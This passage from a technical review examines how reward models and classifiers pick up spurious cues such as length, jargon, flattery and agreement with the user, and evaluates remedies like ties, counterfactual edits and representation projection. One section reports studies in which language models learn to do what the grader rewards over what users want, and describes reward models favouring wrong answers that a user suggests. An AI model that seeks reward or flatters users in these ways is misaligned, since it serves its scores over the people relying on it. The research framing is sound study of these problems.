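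The reward models failed more clearly on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features studied, which also included length and flattery, more of the feature correlated with slightly fewer human votes (−0.12) but higher reward model scores (+0.36). People judged only 100 pairs per feature.

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, uses questions with known correct answers, so the results don't depend on taste. It pairs right and wrong answers in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting). Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on the Skywork data, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B. It chose the right answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, when the wrong answer had the richer style.

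In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They took questions that each model could answer correctly by itself and added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often the suggested answer got the highest score.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
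|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The first column should be 0% and the second 100%. The older model went along with wrong suggestions as often as with right ones. The best of the newer models still failed on nearly a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly before the user spoke up.

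### Balancing length

An obvious remedy is to discard comparisons until the longer answer wins only half of them. But that assumes that length has nothing to do with quality. Suppose that longer answers win 70 of 100 comparisons purely because they are better, and that equally good answers win equally often whatever their length. Balancing the data means discarding 40 of the 70 comparisons that the longer answer won. If the choice of what to discard is random, three sevenths of those comparisons remain, including those between equally good answers. Among equally good answers, the longer one now wins only 30% of the time:

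$$\frac{3/7}{3/7 + 1} = 0.3$$

The reward model therefore learns to penalise length, and a language model trained on its scores may leave out detail that people rightly want.

Something similar seems to have happened to recent reward models. Fein and colleagues gave the five models concise (averaging 171 words) and padded (477 words) correct solutions to school mathematics problems, each paired with a wrong solution. DeBERTa did much better when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a padded correct one. Padding adds no useful detail, but a reward model should still rank a padded correct solution above a wrong one.

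Corrections after training can overshoot too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across a whole set of prompts, the method cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer reward models had a negative correlation after the adjustment, in three cases a stronger one than they had started with. The second result matters more because training compares a language model's answers to one prompt at a time.

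Wang, Donoway and Murfet kept all the comparisons but changed their weights. They estimated how giving each comparison more weight in training would affect the errors on each part of RM-Bench, then retrained with weights chosen to improve accuracy where style is misleading. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on those cases but fell by 14.0 points where the right answer had the richer style, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Because the weights were chosen using RM-Bench, another benchmark, RewardBench 2, is a fairer test, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. The reweighting is worthwhile only if misleading style is common where the model will be used.

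### Pairs of answers that differ in one respect

Counterfactual pairs work for answers as well as reviews. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The original winner was still labeled the better answer in the new pair. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of the test pairs. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

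The increases were predictable from the design. The feature always appears in the rejected response, so the new pairs create the opposite correlation instead of cancelling the original one, just as adding too many favourable reviews containing "horror" would. This helps if a reward model's preference for jargon is far stronger than people's. But the reward models' preference for lists had already matched people's, and their preference for flattery had been weaker, so reducing both moved the models away from human judgement.

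Crome, the method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, is in principle better balanced than training that penalizes an irrelevant feature, because its pairs labeled as ties teach the reward model to ignore the feature. But it depends on a language model to identify which features matter and to change only the intended feature in each edit.

### Separating relevant from irrelevant representations

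Another group of methods changes the reward model instead of the data. Fein and colleagues' version needs no retraining. They average the model's internal representations of padded answers and of concise ones, and take the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1. They then remove that direction from every representation $h$ before the model computes its score:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

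This cut DeBERTa's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark that was not used to find the direction. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed on agreement with the user, because removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage. Agreement is often a good sign, and the models apparently represent good and bad agreement in much the same way.

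Li and colleagues' method, DIR, also needs someone to name the unwanted attribute. It trains the reward model to predict people's choices while limiting how much information about that attribute its internal representation contains, and it can handle nonlinear relations. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* targets several shortcuts at once, including wordiness and an agreeable tone.

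Yang and colleagues try to do without a named attribute. Their model, CausalRM, splits its representation of an answer into two parts and trains them as follows:

1. The reward depends only on the first part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold.
2. A second predictor tries to guess people's choices from the other part, and training alters the representation to make it fail.
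3. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation, so that information can't simply disappear.

To test CausalRM, the researchers planted a shortcut in the dialogue data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then tested on data where the phrase was unrelated to which answer was preferred. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7.

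The reason this works is unclear. The planted phrase predicts the winner in training, so the second step should move it from the "irrelevant" part into the part that determines the reward. The benefit more likely comes from the limit on information in the first step. InfoRM, an earlier method that relies on such a limit alone, lost 4.0 points, so compression may account for most of the benefit. But compression alone isn't safe. Language models trained with InfoRM's scores solved only 48.0% of the mathematics test problems, down from 66.9% before that training, while training with CausalRM's scores raised accuracy to 74.0%.

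As the first section showed, comparisons alone can't reveal which features are spurious, so extra information is needed. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that differences between annotators can supply it under certain conditions. Every annotator must respond to all the relevant factors, and no irrelevant factor may influence every annotator. A project using this method would have to record who made each choice and recruit people with different habits. If everybody likes long answers, the method can't tell length from quality. The paper's experiments cover only the easier case in which someone has named the spurious attribute.

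### Training on ties

People can also say that two answers are equally good. Moya and colleagues add such pairs to the training data as ordinary comparisons, with the winner picked at random. Suppose that the current scores differ by $m = r(A) - r(B)$. Each answer is the winner half of the time, so the average loss is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \ell'(m) = \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

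The derivative is negative when $m < 0$, zero when $m = 0$, and positive when $m > 0$, so the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal.

| Difference in reward ($m$) | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.02 | 0.48 |

If two equally good answers differ in length, only the weight on length affects the difference between their rewards, so training the model to score them equally reduces that weight. In the linear example with weights of 0.33 on quality and 0.13 on length, adding three ties for every seven comparisons changes the weights to 0.36 and 0.08. If the tied answers differ twice as much in length, the weights become 0.38 and 0.04.

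As with complete edits, the method works on every irrelevant feature that happens to differ within the pairs. This gives it an advantage over collecting comparisons in which the better answer is deliberately shorter, which requires someone to suspect first that length is a problem.

Moya and colleagues tested training with ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice, but irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The added ties made up 30% of the training data.

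| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties saw more data, and the researchers did not train a language model with the same number of extra ordinary comparisons instead. But the last two rows used equal amounts of data, so the ten-point difference between them in the last column must come from the kind of tie. In a separate experiment with a smaller network on artificial data, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the researchers raised the number of ordinary comparisons from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

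A project can also use the slope in the table of losses to choose ties. The model learns nothing from a tie to which it already gives equal rewards. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore first trained a model on ordinary comparisons, then picked the ties to which it gave the most unequal rewards. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 random ones. When the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis in an answer, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

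All these ties came from artificial data or automatic edits that didn't change quality. In real use, people would have to judge whether two answers are equally good, and the spurious feature may influence that judgement too. If annotators overrate long answers, the pairs they call equal will tend to contain a long answer that is slightly worse, and training on those pairs would preserve some of the bias. A reader of the researchers' post raised a version of this objection, and the researchers agreed that ties can't make a model better than the most careful judgement available. Ties can still bring the model closer to careful judgement than to hasty judgement, which may justify paying experts to find a few hundred good ones.

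### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues object to corrections that target a single bias. Removing a feature from the reward doesn't remove the pressure to score highly, so the model may learn to exploit another feature, which they call reward bias substitution.

For example, suppose that a language model's longer answers contain more hedging, so that length and expressed confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Both are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the reward model adds one point per unit of each, and $\beta$ is 1. Training then raises average length and average confidence by 0.5 each, because the reward for each feature raises that feature by 1 and lowers the other by 0.5. If developers remove length from the reward, training instead lowers average length by 0.5 and raises average confidence by 1, twice as much as before, although the reward for confidence is unchanged.

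The researchers found a similar pattern in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model, subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token (a word or part of a word), and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
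| Accuracy on TriviaQA's open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, nor did the tendency to give in to the user. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that it did so by driving training towards other sources of reward. Hedging and working towards an answer both take words, so a penalty on words would discourage them even if expressed confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. But it does affect reward models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Both causes probably contributed, and the outcome is equally bad for a developer either way.

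Length is also linked to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict in which Reddit users judged them to be at fault. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour flattery, though it didn't in the training experiment.

Most benchmarks would miss this harm because they score a fixed collection of answers, while the harm appears in the answers that a language model writes after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the fixed collection can distinguish a real improvement from a substitution, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough to rule out a substitution. To check for one, a developer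 would have to train one language model with the old reward and another with the new reward, then compare their answers' accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with the user. Even this comparison can only detect substitutions among the features measured.

The objection applies less to ties and edits that vary many irrelevant features at once than to a length penalty, because they leave fewer features to exploit. In the later hotel experiment, each tie changed seven irrelevant details. A tie that changes only the emojis has the same weakness as the length penalty.

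### The grader as a shortcut

A language model may also learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is more general than learning to write long answers. In ordinary training, this is hard to distinguish from doing what users want, because the two usually coincide. For example, if a model learns that the grader likes a certain programming style and starts to use it, it might be doing so to get the reward or because it has inferred that users like that style too.

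Højmark and colleagues separate the two explanations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They train a model on made-up documents saying that the grader rewards one thing while users or developers want another, then observe which one the model does. They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training, and found that later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

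More varied data often weaken a shortcut because a cue that works in one setting fails in another, but pleasing the grader works in every setting that has one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Adding exceptions to the training data, which fixes most shortcuts, is difficult here because the exceptions are cases in which the grader's scores differ from what people want. Training on them rewards the wrong behaviour unless someone corrects the scores.

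## Using language models in place of annotators

A language model can edit a review in seconds, while a crowd worker needs about five minutes. Some projects still have people label everything a model writes, while others use the edits without anyone reading them. The cheapest methods produce many wrong labels, though these harm training less than one might expect. A more serious risk is that the editing model relies on the same shortcut its edits are meant to correct.

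### People label or revise what a model writes

Polyjuice, a program that Tongshuang Wu, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2021, makes small changes to a sentence, such as adding a negation, changing a quantity or swapping a phrase. The edits aren't designed to produce a particular label, so a person has to label each one. Polyjuice therefore saves people only the writing, but writing takes longer than labelling. If labelling an edited NLI pair takes 45 seconds, Bowman and Dahl's figure for an ordinary pair, it takes about a fifth of the time that Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed to write one.

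Like human edits, the program's edits lack variety. Dixit and colleagues counted 161 negations and 362 simple word swaps in about 2,000 edits of sentences from film reviews. Their own system, CORE, produced 81 negations and 174 swaps in a set of the same size.

In WANLI, an NLI data set from 2022, the model does more of the writing. Its makers looked for MultiNLI examples on which a classifier's confidence fluctuated during training, and had GPT-3 write new examples with similar reasoning. People then revised and labelled the results. When Dixit and colleagues added about 9,000 of these examples to MultiNLI's training set, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9% on HANS and from 83.8% to 84.9% on SNLI. Oddly, accuracy on WANLI's own test set didn't improve. The experiment didn't compare the WANLI examples with human edits.

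### A hundred labels instead of a thousand

*Improving Robustness through Pairwise Generative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) cuts the labelling by training a second classifier to do most of it:

1. Polyjuice edits sentences from film reviews.
2. People label a small share of the edits, for example 10%.
3. The second classifier learns from these. It receives the original sentence, its correct label and the edited sentence, and predicts the label of the edit.
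4. It labels the remaining edits, and the main classifier trains on all of them.

The main classifier can't do this labelling, because it is least reliable on the examples meant to correct it. If it treats "amazing" as praise, it will label "this movie was supposed to be amazing" as positive, and training on that label would reinforce the mistake. The second classifier has an easier task because it is given the original label and only has to learn which changes reverse it, such as inserting "supposed to be".

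The paper reports that using 10% of the human labels improved performance on held-out edits by 18–20% and reduced errors on IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews by 14–21%, about the same as using all the labels. But the full set had only 1,000 labelled edits per task, so the method saved about 900 labels per task, or 11 hours of work at 45 seconds each. It would be more valuable to a project that wanted tens of thousands of edits. The held-out edits also came from Polyjuice, so the results on the reviews are better evidence.

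### Edits that nobody checks

CORE needs no labelling once it is running. For film reviews it works as follows:

1. A search model learns from human edits to find sentences that resemble a given text but express the opposite opinion.
2. For each review, it searches about eight million sentences from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp.
3. A program extracts the main words from the sentences it finds.
4. GPT-3 receives the review, these words, four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues had given their workers. It then edits the review to reverse the sentiment.

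Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of 100 and found wrong labels on 41% of the IMDb edits and 40% of the MultiNLI edits. They still got good results when they trained DeBERTa, another pretrained model, on the IMDb training reviews plus 1,700 edits.

| Added to the training reviews | IMDb | Twitter | SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp | Human-edited IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.0% | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
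| Human edits | 91.3% | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 edits without the search | 91.1% | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| CORE edits | 91.2% | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

CORE's edits did worse than human ones on human-edited reviews but better on all three other sources. They still depended on human work, because the search model had trained on people's edits of the same 1,700 reviews. The texts searched also included Yelp reviews, so Yelp was not entirely new to the system.

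*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allows much larger changes. The program first extracts the things a sentence is about, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and leaves out the opinion words. A version of GPT-2 trained only on positive or only on negative reviews then writes a new sentence with the opposite sentiment, which the program forces to include the extracted words. Generating the whole set took 75 minutes on 32 graphics processors.

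The researchers read 50 of the new sentences and found that only 46% had clearly changed sentiment. Two older programs that make small edits did worse, at 24% and 28%. With so few sentences, each figure could be off by 12 to 14 points.

The next table compares the kinds of edits. For each kind, the researchers added 2,203 edits to the same 8,173 IMDb sentences and trained RoBERTa 30 times on the resulting set.

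| Added to the training sentences | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | Human-edited IMDb | Experts' contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Automatic antonym swaps | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Human edits | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% | 96.1% | 92.8% |

When Howard and colleagues used all the edits of each kind, the generated edits did up to 1.1 points better than the human ones on Yelp and Amazon, but at least 2.5 points worse on Twitter. With training sets of equal size, the two tied on Amazon, as the table shows. Human edits remained clearly better on both sets of edited reviews. Generated edits are therefore a reasonable substitute for human edits on sentiment tasks, where human edits bring only small gains on other sources.

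Raising the number of generated edits from 4,732 to 7,489 improved accuracy on the contrast set but not on Amazon reviews. Howard and colleagues suspect the model was adapting too closely to film reviews.

### Why wrong labels do limited harm

A training set in which 40% of the edits have the wrong label sounds useless, but the linear model from the first section suggests why it can work. Suppose that every edit receives the reversed label and leaves the spurious feature alone, but that a share $q$ of the edits fail to change the robust feature. The spurious feature's covariance with the label still cancels, because that depends only on the reversed labels. Least squares has to solve

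$$2w_r + q\,w_s = 1-q, \qquad q\,w_r + 2w_s = 0$$

With $q = 0.4$, the robust feature gets a weight of 0.31 and the spurious one −0.06. The robust weight is smaller than the 0.5 that perfect edits would give, but the model's answer depends only on the ratio of the two weights. When the spurious feature is pure noise, accuracy is 83.7%, compared with 84.1% for perfect edits and 76.0% without edits.

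This calculation is optimistic because it assumes unlimited data, half of which is edits, whereas CORE's edits made up less than a tenth of the training reviews. With limited data, a weaker robust signal is harder to distinguish from noise.

Wrong labels can also make edits seem less biased than they are. Mislabelling 40% of the examples weakens the link between every word and the label, including words that ought to predict it. Dixit and colleagues report that fewer words strongly predict the label in CORE's edits than in human ones, and they take this as a sign of less bias, but wrong labels could produce the same result.

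### Editing the input at test time

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained model unchanged and edit the text it has to classify:

1. A person names the shortcut and its possible values, for example whether a biography is about a man or a woman. (A program such as UNMASK could suggest candidates.)
2. An editing model writes one version of the text for each value and changes nothing else.
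3. The trained model predicts the label of each version.
4. The method takes a weighted average of the predictions.

If the weights don't depend on which value the text originally had, the average doesn't either, so the shortcut can no longer affect the result. The hard part is choosing the weights. Ideally, each version's weight is the share of training texts with the same relevant content that had this version's shortcut value. The trained model doesn't reveal that share. Under Matton and colleagues' assumptions, its log-odds for the version with value $s$ are

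$$\mathrm{logit}\, f^*(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)}$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the probability that the relevant content alone supports, and the probabilities in $\lambda(s)$ refer to the training data. Comparing two versions gives the difference between their $\lambda$ values but not $f^*(x)$ itself. Suppose that a model gives a biography a 75% chance of describing an attorney in the male version and 25% in the female version. Very different training sets would produce the same two predictions:

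| Men among training attorneys | Men among training paralegals | Correct weight on the male version | Correct probability of "attorney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 37.5% |

Unlabelled test texts don't settle which row applies, because the link between gender and occupation may have changed since training.

The simplest option is to weight every version equally. Matton and colleagues prove that equal weights rank texts in the correct order, although the probabilities may be too high or too low. Another option is to weight each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text. These weights are right only if the model has learned both the training texts and their labels, and if the editor writes every version equally naturally. Matton and colleagues' full method runs three checks on unlabelled texts and uses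 equal weights if any of them fails.

They tested it on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, using two tasks. The first was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, with a user's opinion added at the end. The second was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals. In the training data, 95% of the wrong solutions came with a user's opinion that they were wrong, and 95% of the attorneys were men. The table shows the chance that a model trained only to predict the labels ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

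| Task and method | Link as in training | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original input | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics, average over edits | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Mathematics, model trained on balanced data | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, original input | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Occupation, average over edits | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, model trained on balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |

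Averaging worked about as well as retraining on balanced data for occupations, but not for mathematics. When the link was reversed, averaging raised accuracy on mathematics from 6.4% to only 52.1%, barely better than guessing, while the model trained on balanced data reached 71.5%. Averaging removes a shortcut, but it can't teach the model a skill it never learned because the shortcut was enough. It also lowers performance wherever the shortcut still holds.

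The edits were unusually reliable in this study. For mathematics, a program replaced the sentence containing the opinion. For the biographies, Claude Opus made the edits, Claude Sonnet judged them, and a program checked details such as length and leftover gender words. The researchers kept only those paralegal biographies that the editor could rewrite in every required version, so the test leaves out the texts that are hardest to edit.

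### When the generator relies on the same shortcut

Edits that are added to the training data work best if the editing model leaves the spurious feature unchanged. In the earlier example, "horror" occurs in 30 positive and 70 negative reviews. If the editing model also associates the word with negative reviews, it might delete "horror" from the 70 reviews it makes positive but keep it in the 30 it makes negative. Originals and edits together would then contain 30 positive and 100 negative reviews with the word, so the positive share would fall from 30% to 23% instead of rising to 50%. Checking the labels with a second model would not reveal the problem, because every label is correct.

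Dixit and colleagues' NLI results show that a generator's overuse of one kind of edit can harm the model trained on its output. GPT-3 often just negated the hypothesis when it had no retrieved words to work with, changing "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135". It used negation in 1,400 of about 9,500 edits, twice as often as CORE. Training on GPT-3's edits lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%, while training on CORE's raised it to 72.6%. HANS tests reliance on word overlap, so the extra negations may not be the direct cause of the drop. Giving GPT-3 retrieved text isn't enough to prevent a drop, since accuracy fell to 60.5% when an ordinary keyword search replaced CORE's trained one.

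Going further, a model can supply its own training labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, mostly by training it on its own answers. One of their experiments planted a shortcut in restaurant reviews:

1. They kept only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that don't, and trained language models on 2,019 of them to predict the sentiment.
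2. Each model labelled further reviews itself. There were five ways of producing the labels, such as keeping the most confident of three answers or having the model revise a draft.
3. The model then trained on its own labels.
4. The researchers measured how often it followed the ambiance rule on 4,279 reviews where the rule gives the wrong answer.

Two other methods trained the models to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. The experiment included five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, usually with five runs per method. It also included two models with 70 billion parameters, with one run per labelling method.

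Before this second round of training, the models followed the rule on an average of 40.3% of the test reviews. Afterwards, they relied on it less in about half of the runs (86 of 173). None of the seven methods had a statistically significant effect on its own. The 70-billion-parameter models, however, relied on the rule less in nine of ten runs, with an average fall of 25.5 points. Ten runs are too few to establish that larger models correct themselves.

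So consistency training did not generally entrench this shortcut, despite the paper's title. It did amplify agreement with users who gave wrong answers to arithmetic problems. This agreement fell in only 43 of 174 runs. Selecting answers with a separate reward model, which may have its own biases, reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs.

The neutral result for restaurant reviews still counts against replacing annotators with models. A model's own labels add no information about which features matter. If the reviews in the second step passed through the same filter, as seems likely, even perfect labels would have matched the shortcut. The evidence is indirect, though, because the models labelled reviews rather than editing them, and the researchers had planted the shortcut deliberately.

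### What people should still check

A person should first check whether the label fits the edited text. Howard and colleagues hid the intended label and which program made the edit from their checkers, which is sensible because a checker who sees the intended label may simply accept it. Checkers also need a way to mark a text as unclear or ungrammatical.

The "horror" example shows the need for a separate check on whether the suspected cue survived the edit. A program can do this when the cue is a word, but a person has to judge whether the editor changed the genre or tone. The check is best done separately for edits in each direction, since the damage in the example came from treating the two directions differently. Listing the words the editor most often adds for each label would also reveal overused negations.

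How many edits to check depends on the question. If a share $p$ of the checked edits are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for a random sample of $n$ edits.

| What the project wants to know | Edits to check |
|---|---|
| An error rate near 40%, to within 10 points | about 90 |
| An error rate near 40%, to within 5 points | about 370 |
| An error rate near 10%, to within 5 points | about 140 |
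| That the error rate is below 5%, if the check finds no errors | about 60 |
| Whether two groups differ, if their true error rates are 10% and 20% | about 200 in each group |

The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This comparison, for example between edits of reviews with and without "horror", is the most useful one for finding a shared shortcut. At 45 seconds per label, two people could each check all 400 edits in five hours. A new generator, prompt or type of text needs a new sample, because the old error rate may no longer apply.

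Checking a sample of the labels is enough for training data, but people should check every label in a test set. For this reason, Howard and colleagues decided against using their generated sentences as a test set. If 40% of the labels in a two-label test set were wrong, a perfect classifier would score 60%, and a classifier that made the same mistakes as the generator could score higher.
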